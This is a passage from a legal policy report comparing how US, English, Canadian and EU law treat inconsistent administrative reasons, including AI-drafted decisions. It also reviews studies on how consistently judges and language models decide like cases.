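Writing for the majority in *American Whitewater v. FERC*, Rogers (2026) located the inconsistency "not in outcomes, but in the legal rules". FERC had announced that it would not consider the other factors unless a late applicant had a good excuse. In several cases it then admitted late applicants because of those other factors, either without asking about an excuse or while accepting a weak one. This is a failure of reason consistency, even if every result could be defended on its facts. A FERC commissioner had complained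 in 2021 that the agency was "dependably inconsistent" about late requests.

FERC's lawyers argued that most of the other applicants had been less late. Rogers replied that the length of the delay was not FERC's stated reason, and that FERC had no settled policy on how late was too late. Pan answered that FERC had mentioned both the nine months and the group's experience when it explained why the excuse was inadequate, and she did not see how anyone could judge an excuse for lateness without asking how late the person was. Her point is strong, and the dispute shows that judges can disagree about a decision's stated reason even when they have the full text.

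Pan also objected that the court had overturned a decision that followed FERC's strict policy, when the lenient decisions were the faulty ones. But people whom FERC lets in late have no reason to sue, so this kind of inconsistency will usually reach a court through someone who was treated strictly.

### The English position

The English courts have a less demanding rule. In 2008, the Office of Fair Trading, then the competition regulator, found that 13 companies had broken competition law. Six of them, including the tobacco company Gallaher, admitted it in return for smaller fines. When one of the six, TM Retail, asked what would happen if another company appealed and won, the regulator assured TM Retail that it would share the benefit. Six companies appealed, and all won. The regulator then repaid TM Retail's fine with a contribution towards interest, but refused to repay Gallaher's.

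The Court of Appeal held that the regulator had to treat the companies equally unless it could justify the difference. In *R (Gallaher Group Ltd and others) v The Competition and Markets Authority* (2018), the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Lord Carnwath said consistency was generally desirable but not an absolute rule, and held that English law has no distinct principle of equal treatment. He added that the regulator had sufficient justification for the difference, if it needed any. TM Retail had relied on the regulator's assurance and would have had a strong case for a late appeal, whereas Gallaher had knowingly taken the risk that others would appeal and win.

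Two of the other judges were concerned about repeating errors. Lord Sumption thought the regulator's mistake was to give TM Retail the assurance, not to withhold it from everyone else. Lord Briggs thought that an authority that must either repeat a mistake or treat people unequally should itself decide which to do, and that a court should interfere only if the decision is unlawful or irrational.

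English courts can still treat inconsistency as evidence of irrationality. Goudie (2018), in *Administrative Law Principles*, says this is now the usual way inconsistency comes before a court. Carter, in *Public and regulatory*, reads the judgment as requiring officials to have a valid reason for different treatment but letting them judge what counts as one, subject to review for rationality. Claimants sometimes succeed. Perry cites a 2004 case in which the High Court found it unreasonable for the same legislation to treat mushroom pickers differently from other agricultural workers.

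The main argument against a separate ground of review is that an authority could comply by treating everyone equally badly or by repeating a known mistake. The UK Constitutional Law Association's *Against Consistency as a Ground of Review* (2020) calls this the levelling-down objection. It counts heavily against a duty to match earlier decisions, but it is less of a problem for the American duty, because an agency never has to repeat a mistake it is willing to admit. FERC could have said it had been too generous to DTE in approving market prices, provided it gave its reasons for thinking so.

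Perry wants English courts to go further and enforce his principle that officials should follow the decision in a like case unless they are better placed to decide correctly. A common objection is that judges lack the expertise to apply such duties. He replies that judges compare cases when they distinguish a precedent, and compare people's reliability when they choose between expert witnesses. His proposal would probably not have helped Gallaher, because TM Retail had relied on the assurance, which made the two cases different. It would make more difference to someone like Hickey, whose case nobody could distinguish from Jim Robinson's.

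The choice of rule would matter to Ben if the authority had refused him after granting Ana's application. An American court would ask the authority to explain the difference, and the authority could cite only a street name. In England, Ben would need to persuade the court that the refusal was irrational. The authority could reply that its guidance left open how to weigh a child against savings, so the refusal was reasonable on its own. Ben's best answer would be that the same authority had no reason to decide the two cases differently in the same week.

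### Canada after *Vavilov*

Canadian law combines parts of both approaches. In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that agencies need not follow their earlier decisions the way courts follow precedent. But people affected by a decision can expect agencies to treat like cases generally alike, and the result should not depend merely on which official decides. An agency that departs from a longstanding practice or an established line of its decisions must explain the departure in its reasons. Otherwise, the decision is unreasonable and a court can set it aside.

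Canadian courts treat consistency as part of a wider test of reasonableness, as in England, and require the agency to explain an inconsistency, as in the United States. This duty depends on an established practice, so a single earlier letter like Ana's might not trigger it, but a few hundred letters that ranked a child above savings probably would.

### What courts infer, and what the winner gets

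An unexplained inconsistency does not show which of the two decisions was wrong. Courts usually conclude only that the agency has not given them reasoning they can review. Occasionally they also doubt that the stated reason was the real one.

Prado did so in *Noranda*. Noranda ran an alumina refinery in Louisiana and received penalties of $38,573 for failing to test for mercury. The manager who handled such matters resigned on the day the notice arrived. A colleague mistook it for a bill, the company paid, and the deadline for contesting the penalties passed. The mine safety commission refused to reopen the case because the mistake resulted from "an inadequate or unreliable internal processing system", which it treated as ruling out a second chance.

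The commission reopened the cases of two other companies that had done much the same. One blamed an error in its internal mail, and the other explained that its safety manager had been away for Christmas. The commission did not mention the rule in either case. Prado concluded that a poor internal system was "merely a reason the Commission cites when it chooses to deny" a request, rather than the cause of its refusals.

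In this report's terms, Prado found the stated reason unfaithful. He did this without access to the commissioners' thinking, by looking for cases where the reason applied but the commission had decided the other way. His inference is limited because he relied on a handful of cases, and a busy commission may leave a rule out of a short order granting a request because it expects nobody to object. But the commission had stated the rule without exceptions, so it needed to explain each of those cases, and it never did.

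Even so, Noranda did not win the right to contest its penalties. The court sent the case back and told the commission to describe the factors it had actually used, adding that the commission "may very well deny" the request again. Sending a case back, called a remand, is the usual remedy in American law. The court may also cancel, or vacate, the original decision in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit vacated FERC's orders against American Whitewater and told FERC to reconsider. Edwards left the postal order in place while the commission worked out a clearer standard, because the disputed barcode requirement was already on hold.

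A fresh decision can come too late to help much. In December 2025, seven months before American Whitewater won its case, FERC approved the plan to leave the Niangua dam standing. If FERC now lets the group join the proceedings, the group can ask FERC to reopen that approval, but it will be arguing against a decision FERC has already made.

Courts sometimes decide the matter themselves when only one result is possible. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies, and an official cancelled his certificate of Canadian citizenship. The Supreme Court of Canada found the official's interpretation of the law unreasonable and saw no point in sending the case back, so he remained a citizen. Courts are unlikely to do this where the law allows more than one result, because they would be exercising discretion that belongs to the agency.

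The outcome in *Chenery* was more typical. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let company managers benefit from shares they bought while their company was reorganising. The managers won in the Supreme Court in 1943 because the commission had relied on a mistaken view of the case law. The commission then reached the same result based on its own experience of reorganisations, and the Court upheld the decision in 1947.

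## What does the law now require of reasons given by AI?

American courts expect an agency to explain why it treated two similar people differently, but that only helps someone who knows about the other case. Ben cannot rely on Ana's letter unless he has seen it, and laws on automated decisions mostly entitle him to an explanation of his own decision but not to information about hers. Where the law does call for comparing cases, it usually assigns this to the decision-maker or a regulator, who usually compare groups, such as men and women, instead of individuals in the same position.

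| Law | What one person can get | Who compares cases |
|---|---|---|
| US Administrative Procedure Act | A brief statement of why an agency refused a request | The agency, if a challenger points to a like case |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The main reasons for refusing credit | Bank examiners looking for discrimination |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | An explanation of how an automated decision used their data | Possibly a court or data protection authority |
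| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Nobody, under this article |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | An explanation of how and why the government reached the decision | The department, by monitoring results |

### American agencies

The Administrative Procedure Act applies to federal agencies whether or not they use AI. It normally requires an agency that refuses a written request to give a brief statement of its grounds. In 2026, the *Yale Journal on Regulation* ran a symposium on its blog about how the Act applies when AI does part of an agency's work. Dooling and Ascher's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act* mentions that the Department of Veterans Affairs implied in a final rule that it had used AI but declined to disclose how.

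In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, the law professor Coglianese asked ChatGPT whether the Environmental Protection Agency should tighten its limit on ozone in the air. It recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60 and gave plausible reasons. Coglianese argues that the agency could not lawfully adopt the new limit based on that answer alone. A language model can draw on the large amount of existing text about ozone to produce a convincing argument without comparing the effects of different limits. The agency would still have to review the health evidence, consider the alternatives (including keeping the present limit) and explain its choice.

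He does not object to agencies using AI for important decisions, provided they validate it by showing that it performs as intended. He thinks an agency would almost certainly be acting arbitrarily if it deliberately refused to use a tool proven to do better than people. But validation is much easier for decisions that an agency makes repeatedly. The Environmental Protection Agency sets essentially one national standard per pollutant, so nobody can count how often a chatbot gets such standards right.

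A grant scheme involves thousands of similar applications, so Coglianese's argument leaves more room for AI there. The argument also makes the choice of measure important. If the housing authority validated its model by checking how often officers agreed with its decisions, Ana's and Ben's grants would both count as successes, even though their letters contradict each other. Validation could detect inconsistent reasons only if the authority made consistent reasons one of the model's intended results.

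Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, would have agencies explain their methods as well as their conclusions. Courts already require this when an agency relies on a mathematical model. The agency must state its assumptions and defend any part of the model that someone challenges. By analogy, an agency that relies on a language model would have to explain how it chose the model, what instructions it gave, how it checked the results and why it considers them reliable. Ascher and Lewis have in mind a plan by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations, which allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal. They think an agency that approves such drafts without real deliberation has not done the reasoning the Administrative Procedure Act requires.

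Jones and Ünel expect courts to ask for less. In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, they predict that judges will mostly look at the finished rule. If it addresses the evidence and the main objections and is coherently explained, a court is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI unless something else makes it suspicious. If the reasoning is inconsistent, the court will strike the rule down whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Jones and Ünel acknowledge that staff may be unable to confirm that an AI system's justification reflects how it reached its answer, but they do not think this alone makes the rule unlawful.

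The disagreement matters for decisions like Ben's. A court that read only his letter would find nothing wrong with it, but if the authority had to defend its method, Ben's lawyer could ask whether anyone had compared the model's letters with each other. Neither paper proposes a duty to make that comparison. Both are mainly about regulations, which apply to everyone at once, so the problem of treating like cases alike hardly comes up.

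Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, suggest three things that should make courts look more closely:

- the legislature left the agency a lot of room for value judgements
- the AI did substantive work, such as drafting or analysis, instead of finding or summarising documents
- the subject affects people's rights or safety

They too discuss regulations, but all three factors would apply to the emergency grants. The guidance leaves officers to balance a child against savings, the model drafts the reasons, and a refusal can leave a family without a home. A court that accepted these factors would presumably examine the authority's use of the model closely, although they do not specify what the court should look for.

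An older American law, the Freedom of Information Act, does more to help people find like cases. It requires federal agencies to make their final opinions and orders in individual cases available to the public, and lets them remove identifying details to protect privacy. An agency generally cannot use an earlier decision as precedent against someone unless it has published and indexed that decision or the person already knew of it. If a similar rule applied to the housing authority, Carla's adviser could search for Ana's letter instead of finding it by luck.

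### Refused credit

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific main reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they could not escape this duty by using an algorithm too complex to explain. The bureau could withdraw that advice, but only Congress can abolish the duty to give reasons, because it comes from the Act.

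A rejected applicant might learn that her debts were too high for her income, but not that the same lender had approved someone with the same debts and income. The regulation also requires lenders to keep consumer applications and the reasons they gave for refusals for 25 months, however, which allows someone else to make the comparison. Under procedures that federal banking regulators adopted in 2009, examiners can compare the files of rejected applicants from one group, such as Black applicants, with those of approved white applicants. If some approved applicants were no better qualified, the lender has to explain why it treated them differently.

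This is close to the comparison Ben needs, because the examiner has both files and asks whether a relevant difference justifies the result. But the procedures are meant to find discrimination. If a lender's model gave contradictory reasons to two applicants of the same race, sex and age, an examiner would have no particular reason to compare their files.

### The Vienna phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide how much information this right covers. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy.

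Dun & Bradstreet told CK little except that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. It claimed that anything further was a trade secret. The information it provided also seemed wrong, because it showed that she had very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

A Vienna court asked an expert what CK would need. The expert listed the data the company had used about her, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. To let her check this information, the expert added a list of scores the company had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With that list, CK could have tested the company's account of its formula against other people's results. She would probably have needed some information about those people too,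 which is why the court also asked about the privacy of third parties.

The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, since few people could understand either. But it must still give an explanation, even if its system is complex. The Court also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had arrived at a bad assessment of CK when the account it gave her pointed to a good one.

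The Court did not decide whether CK could have the list of other people's scores. If a company believes that the information it owes someone includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A judge may therefore be able to compare cases that the applicant cannot see, but the ruling does not require anyone to make the comparison.

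The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. Explanations of this kind can help people compare decisions. Suppose the authority had to tell Ana and Ben what would have happened if neither had received an eviction notice. According to the reasons in their letters, Ana would still have got her grant and Ben would not, even though both would have been in exactly Carla's position. Each explanation would concern only the person who asked for it, but anyone who saw both would see the contradiction.

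The GDPR right mainly covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. An officer signs each of the authority's letters, so even in an EU country the authority might argue that the right did not apply. The argument would be weak if officers signed whatever the model drafted. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company receiving it relies heavily on it.

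### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a decision is not fully automated. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation to explain the AI system's role and the "main elements" of the decision. The high-risk systems are those the Act lists for uses such as recruitment, education, migration and access to essential services. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

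It is less clear when people can start to use this right. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) had told consumers that Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but it did not postpone Article 86, which is in another chapter. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that all provisions the regulation left unchanged began to apply on the original date, unless they were already in force.

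Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. An organisation could argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. Someone seeking an explanation could reply that the Act already lists the relevant uses and that lawmakers chose not to delay this right. Neither Article 86 nor the amended timetable resolves this dispute.

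The Act also makes an exception for high-risk systems already in use before the new date. It applies to them only once their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that introduced a benefits tool in 2026 and left it unchanged might have until then to comply.

Even when Article 86 applies in full, it would add little to what Ben already has. His letter contains the main elements of the decision, and the authority would only need to add that a language model had drafted it. The article does not require the authority to mention Ana, or to check that the explanation it gives Ben is consistent with the one it gave her.

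### Canada's directive

Canada regulates automated decisions by federal departments through a Treasury Board directive first issued in 2019. The directive is binding policy but not a statute. It covers systems that help officials decide as well as those that replace them, so a department can't avoid it by having an officer sign each draft. The department must first complete a questionnaire that places the system in one of four impact levels. At the lowest level, a general public explanation of how the system works can be enough. Above that, someone who is refused a benefit should get a meaningful explanation of how and why the decision was made.

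The directive also imposes duties on departments that cover many cases at once. They must test their data for unintended bias before launching a system, document its decisions, and monitor its results for unintended outcomes. A department could reasonably treat contradictory letters as an unintended outcome and look for them, but the directive does not require this. The monitoring might still help an applicant in court, because Canadian agencies must explain a departure from established practice, and a department that monitors its system properly will find it hard to claim that it did not know its own practice.

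### Checks on groups and records of reasons

In the EU, developers of high-risk systems will have to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, but this duty has been postponed to December 2027. For other systems, the 2026 amendments allow developers and users to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the new article expressly creates no duty to check for bias. The European Parliament and Council also gave public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documents created under the Act when they need them for their work. An equality body could use this power to investigate a benefits system without waiting for an individual to complain.

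English law already requires public authorities to make some checks of this kind. South Wales Police used facial recognition cameras to search crowds for wanted people, and Ed Bridges challenged this in court. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached its equality duty because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Bridges did not have to prove that it was biased. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their duty.

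The housing authority has the same equality duty, so it should check whether its model treats some groups, for example disabled applicants, worse than others. That check would not detect contradictory reasons like those in Ana's and Ben's letters.

Finding those contradictions requires records of individual cases. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. It will also require organisations using these systems to keep the logs for at least six months. These duties are also in the postponed chapter. Six months would be long enough to compare Ana's case with Ben's and probably with Carla's, but only if the logs can be matched to the factors in each application and the reasons in each letter. A log showing only when the system ran and which version the authority used would not be enough.

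Another gap in most of these laws is that they require reasons mainly for refusals. An American agency has to state its grounds when it denies a request, and a lender has to do so when it turns down an applicant. Article 86 covers only people who think a decision has harmed them. Ana and Ben both got their grants, so rules like these would not have required the authority to give either of them a reason. That would matter to Grace, who has no child, because her claim to a grant under the reason model depends entirely on the reason in Ben's letter.

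## How consistently do human judges and AI systems decide like cases?

Laws on automated decisions seldom require anyone to check whether like cases get the same result. Researchers have checked this for judges and for language models, usually by comparing outcomes rather than stated reasons. Some find models far more consistent than judges, while others find that a model can change its answer when asked the same question twice. Both findings can be true because the studies measure different kinds of consistency on different kinds of cases.

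### How often judges match themselves and each other

Judges rarely see the same case twice, so measuring their consistency requires finding cases similar enough to compare. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Magistrates there decide whether people accused of the more serious misdemeanours can go home on a personal bond, which is a promise to return to court, or must put up money first. The data cover 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025 and 21 magistrates, who refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases.

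The researchers described each case by features such as the offence, the defendant's age and the number of previous warrants. They then measured how far apart two cases were:

d(x, y) = √(Σ wₖ(xₖ − yₖ)²)

Here xₖ and yₖ are the values of feature k in the two cases, put on a common scale, and wₖ is that feature's weight. For each pair of magistrates, the researchers drew about 1,000 sets of three cases, each with a starting case from the first magistrate, a similar case from the same magistrate and a similar case from the second.

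When the same magistrate decided two similar cases, the results matched 76% of the time overall, and between 60% and 80% of the time for most magistrates. Two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. These figures measure outcome consistency, and they suggest that a defendant's chance of going home depended heavily on which magistrate was on duty. Each magistrate followed a pattern. For 17 of the 21, a short decision tree (a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order) reproduced at least 85% of the decisions the researchers kept for analysis. But the patterns differed between magistrates. Models trained to imitate two of them gave opposite answers for 94% of defendants aged 24 or under.

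As with individual fairness, the result depends on how much weight each feature gets. Manchanda and colleagues gave extra weight to features they had found important, including age. Age helped predict every magistrate's decisions, but that does not show that it should affect them. If it should not, some of the pairs that looked dissimilar were like cases.

The court records also leave out things the magistrates knew. In about 18% of cases, none of the simple models that fitted a magistrate's decisions well predicted the result correctly. The researchers read 100 of these cases and traced every one to a mistake on a form, a criminal record in another county or a detail from the hearing. In one pair of family assaults, the recorded features were similar, but the magistrate granted only one defendant a personal bond because the other's violence was worse. The researchers removed all the unpredictable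 cases before measuring consistency. This eliminated some false inconsistencies, but it probably also made the magistrates look more consistent than they are, because it excluded decisions that did not fit their usual patterns.

When one result is much more common than the other, chance agreement is well above 50%, so the researchers are wrong to describe 55% agreement as close to random guessing. If every magistrate refused 82.5% of defendants, the decisions in two cases picked at random would match about 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). Agreement of 76% is only modestly higher than that. Agreement of 55% is so far below 71% that the magistrates' refusal rates probably differ widely, unless the sampling favoured the rarer result.

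National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) cites a 1999 study of American federal courts by James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith. They estimated that in 1986–87, just before federal sentencing guidelines took effect, the average sentences imposed by two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. The figure compares averages over many cases, so it does not identify any two offenders whom the courts treated differently.

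### Where the law gives a clear answer

Experimenters can control likeness more closely by writing one case and changing a single detail. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated on OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment was a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, based on a real prosecution at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The versions varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported or opposed the lower court's decision. The model received the same materials as the judges, which *Cyber-U* (Norton and Rapoport) lists as the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the statute and the lower court's opinion.

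Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) had also given the case to 91 students from elite law schools, who behaved much as GPT-4o later did. Tech.co's *Study* reports that GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%, and that sympathy swayed the judges 65% of the time. That last figure is hard to interpret because each judge saw only one version of the case, so nobody knows how the same judge would have decided another. With four versions and 31 judges, only about eight judges read each version.

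Making the defendant more sympathetic should not change the result, so it tests outcome consistency. Reversing the precedent tests whether the result changes when it should. A model that upheld every conviction would pass the first test and fail the second, so a finding of consistency means little unless the researchers also changed something that should affect the result.

Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested GPT-5 on a more technical question. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied in a car accident case. Some judges were to imagine themselves sitting in Wyoming, which follows an old rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. Others were to imagine themselves in South Dakota, which uses an open standard under which the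 court applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers also varied where the accident happened and which side deserved sympathy.

GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of cases, and the judges did so in 52%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did. A system that always finds the one correct answer must have both repeat and outcome consistency, so these results are the strongest evidence in favour of the models. However, the original experiment had already been published, and GPT-5's training data may have included discussions of it.

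The judges may have decided quite consistently even though their 52% score is close to chance. Spamann and Klerman report that judges who were supposed to use the modern standard tended to apply the old rule instead. In this experiment, the two pointed to different states. A judge who always used the old rule would therefore score about 50%, being right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota, while treating like accidents alike. The score is a much better measure of whether the judges followed the law than of whether they agreed with one another. The original researchers found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. This differs from the finding on sympathy in the war crimes case, so it would be wrong to conclude that judges generally decide by sympathy.

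Two other comparisons had results similar to Posner and Saran's. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models' answers varied far less than the people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences again varied much less and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were.

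The comparison slightly favors the models, because the 123 judges are separate people with different careers and outlooks, whereas repeated answers from one model come from a single decision-maker. In Harris County, for example, magistrates agreed with themselves far more often than with each other. A sentence close to the average can also be wrong. If judges as a group were too harsh, a model that always gave their average sentence would always be too harsh. Still, an offender's sentence depends partly on which judge hears the case, and replacing many judges with one model would remove that source of luck.

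### Asking the same question again

Results are much worse when researchers measure repeat consistency by running the identical case many times. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on real disputes, each setting out the facts and both sides' arguments and asking which side should win. Even with the temperature set to zero to make the answers as predictable as possible, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes picked different winners on different runs. The questions were deliberately hard. A careful reader can settle the choice between Kansas and Nebraska from the materials, but may not be able to settle a case that went to court because both sides had good arguments. In such a case the model's probabilities for the two results are likely to be closer together, so small disturbances can change which one it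 gives.

The test that National Law Review describes shows the same effect of difficulty. It ran each task 1,000 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, with settings chosen to keep the answers stable. Knowledge tasks were multiple-choice questions like those in a bar exam. Analysis tasks required the model to apply legal principles to new facts, and research tasks required it to find and cite authorities. The ranges below run from the least to the most consistent model.

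| Task | Simpler version | More complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Analysis | 62–92% | 17–61% |
| Research | 21–75% | Below 26% |

Answers counted as consistent only if both the conclusion and the reasoning matched, so the models may have agreed on outcomes more often than the table suggests. Even so, the gap between the first row and the others is too large to ignore. These models would have scored almost perfectly on a multiple-choice test, but deciding a grant is much more like the analysis tasks.

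Developers also use language models to judge which of two AI-written answers is better. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict for that pair. Each model gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight or more of the pairs, but on another eight, more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from the most common one. The highest figure for any pair was 56%, which is possible because the models could also declare a tie.

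These were not legal cases, and Yagubyan chose pairs of answers of nearly equal quality to make the test demanding. When the models scored each answer separately, the two scores differed by less than half a point out of ten on average. The order of the two answers also varied from run to run, so order rather than chance may have caused some of the reversals. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in 72% of the pairs. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it.

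If applications for emergency grants follow the same pattern, the housing authority's average rate of inconsistency would be a poor guide to how consistently the model would decide any one application. Most applicants would get the same decision however many times the model ran, but for a minority with finely balanced cases, the decision would be close to random, and they couldn't tell this from their letters. Running the model repeatedly can identify these cases and make the results more consistent. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% probability of matching the 50-run verdict.

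### Changing the wording or an irrelevant detail

A model can give the same answer every time it reads one file and still treat Ben differently from Ana because his file is worded differently. A version of this problem has already arisen in American courts, where some judges have asked AI models about a word's ordinary meaning. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the answer did not decide the case. Purushothama, Min and colleagues tested this method in *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025) and found that changing the format of the question could change the model's answer, even though the legal issue stayed the same. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein also conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that the method is not yet reliable enough for judges to use.

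Yagubyan's graders had the same weakness. A second set of instructions with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of the 20 cases tested (25%). Running the model many times does not fix this, because each set of instructions can produce a stable majority, but for opposite verdicts.

The order of the papers in a file can matter too. Wills tested GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 on simplified criminal cases, using a task in which the order of evidence had already swayed people. Order also affected both models' judgements, but GPT-5.2's less. An officer who scans Ben's bank statement before his eviction notice could therefore change Ben's chances without meaning to.

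The largest test of irrelevant details is Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*. They started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and produced 177,100 versions of the facts by changing one detail at a time. The 65 kinds of detail included the defendant's sex and ethnicity, the level of the court and whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out combinations in which a detail could properly matter, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. For each of 16 models, they then calculated:

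Inconsistency = Σ wₗpₗ / Σ wₗ

Here pₗ is the proportion of judgments in which changing detail l changed the model's output, and wₗ reflects the number of usable cases for that detail. This directly measures outcome consistency, and Hu and colleagues found inconsistency across the 16 models.

The measure also picks up some random variation. If a model gives 36 months on one run and 38 on the next for an unchanged file, it may vary in the same way when someone changes the defendant's sex, and the formula would count that as an effect of the change. To separate random variation from real effects, the researchers also checked whether changing a detail moved sentences in a particular direction. It often did, especially for personal characteristics such as sex and ethnicity. More inconsistent models tended to show less of this bias, perhaps because random variation hides it. An authority that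 made its model more stable could therefore also make a bias easier to see.

Rerunning a model on an unchanged file does produce random noise. But a model that favours whichever answer comes first, or gives different sentences depending on the defendant's sex, is following a pattern that an overseer can look for. This evidence casts doubt on the National Law Review article's claim that human inconsistency is patterned while AI inconsistency is random noise with no identifiable trigger.

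### One model or several

Using one model for every applicant removes the differences between individual officers, but it makes the choice of model very important. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 answers from five models to a standard question in contract law. The question is whether someone who has promised to do a job should break the contract for a better offer if they can fully compensate the other side. When nothing indicated that the user was a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Each model was very consistent, but two clients with the same problem would usually have received opposite advice if one had asked GPT-5 and the other Claude.

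Models from different companies can also agree surprisingly closely. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to the Thai bar exam. For each answer, all the graders had the same question, model answer and official grading rules. On ten of the answers, where the rules were clear, all 29 graders gave similar marks. The other five answers were to a single question, and the rules did not specify how to mark a candidate who reached the right result without citing the decisive section of the law. On these five, two examiners gave between 6 and 8 out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2.

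Twenty-two of the models marked at or near the level of the two more generous examiners, three fell between those two and the strict examiner, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict one. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Over all 15 answers, alpha was 0.36 for the three examiners and 0.77 for a panel of Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. On the ten answers with clear rules, it was 0.75 for both groups.

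This study is small, with only one disputed question, but it separates two causes of consistency that most of the other studies treat as one. On the ten clear answers, the graders agreed because they were following the rules. On the rest, the models agreed because they shared a preference that the rules did not require. An authority that saw five models rank a child above savings might wrongly conclude that its guidance had settled the point.

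The contract question had no grading rules or model answer, which may explain why the models diverged there and not in Thailand. Emergency grants fall between the two, because the guidance lists the factors but not how much weight each should get. GPT-5's perfect score on choice of law is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat Ana and Ben.

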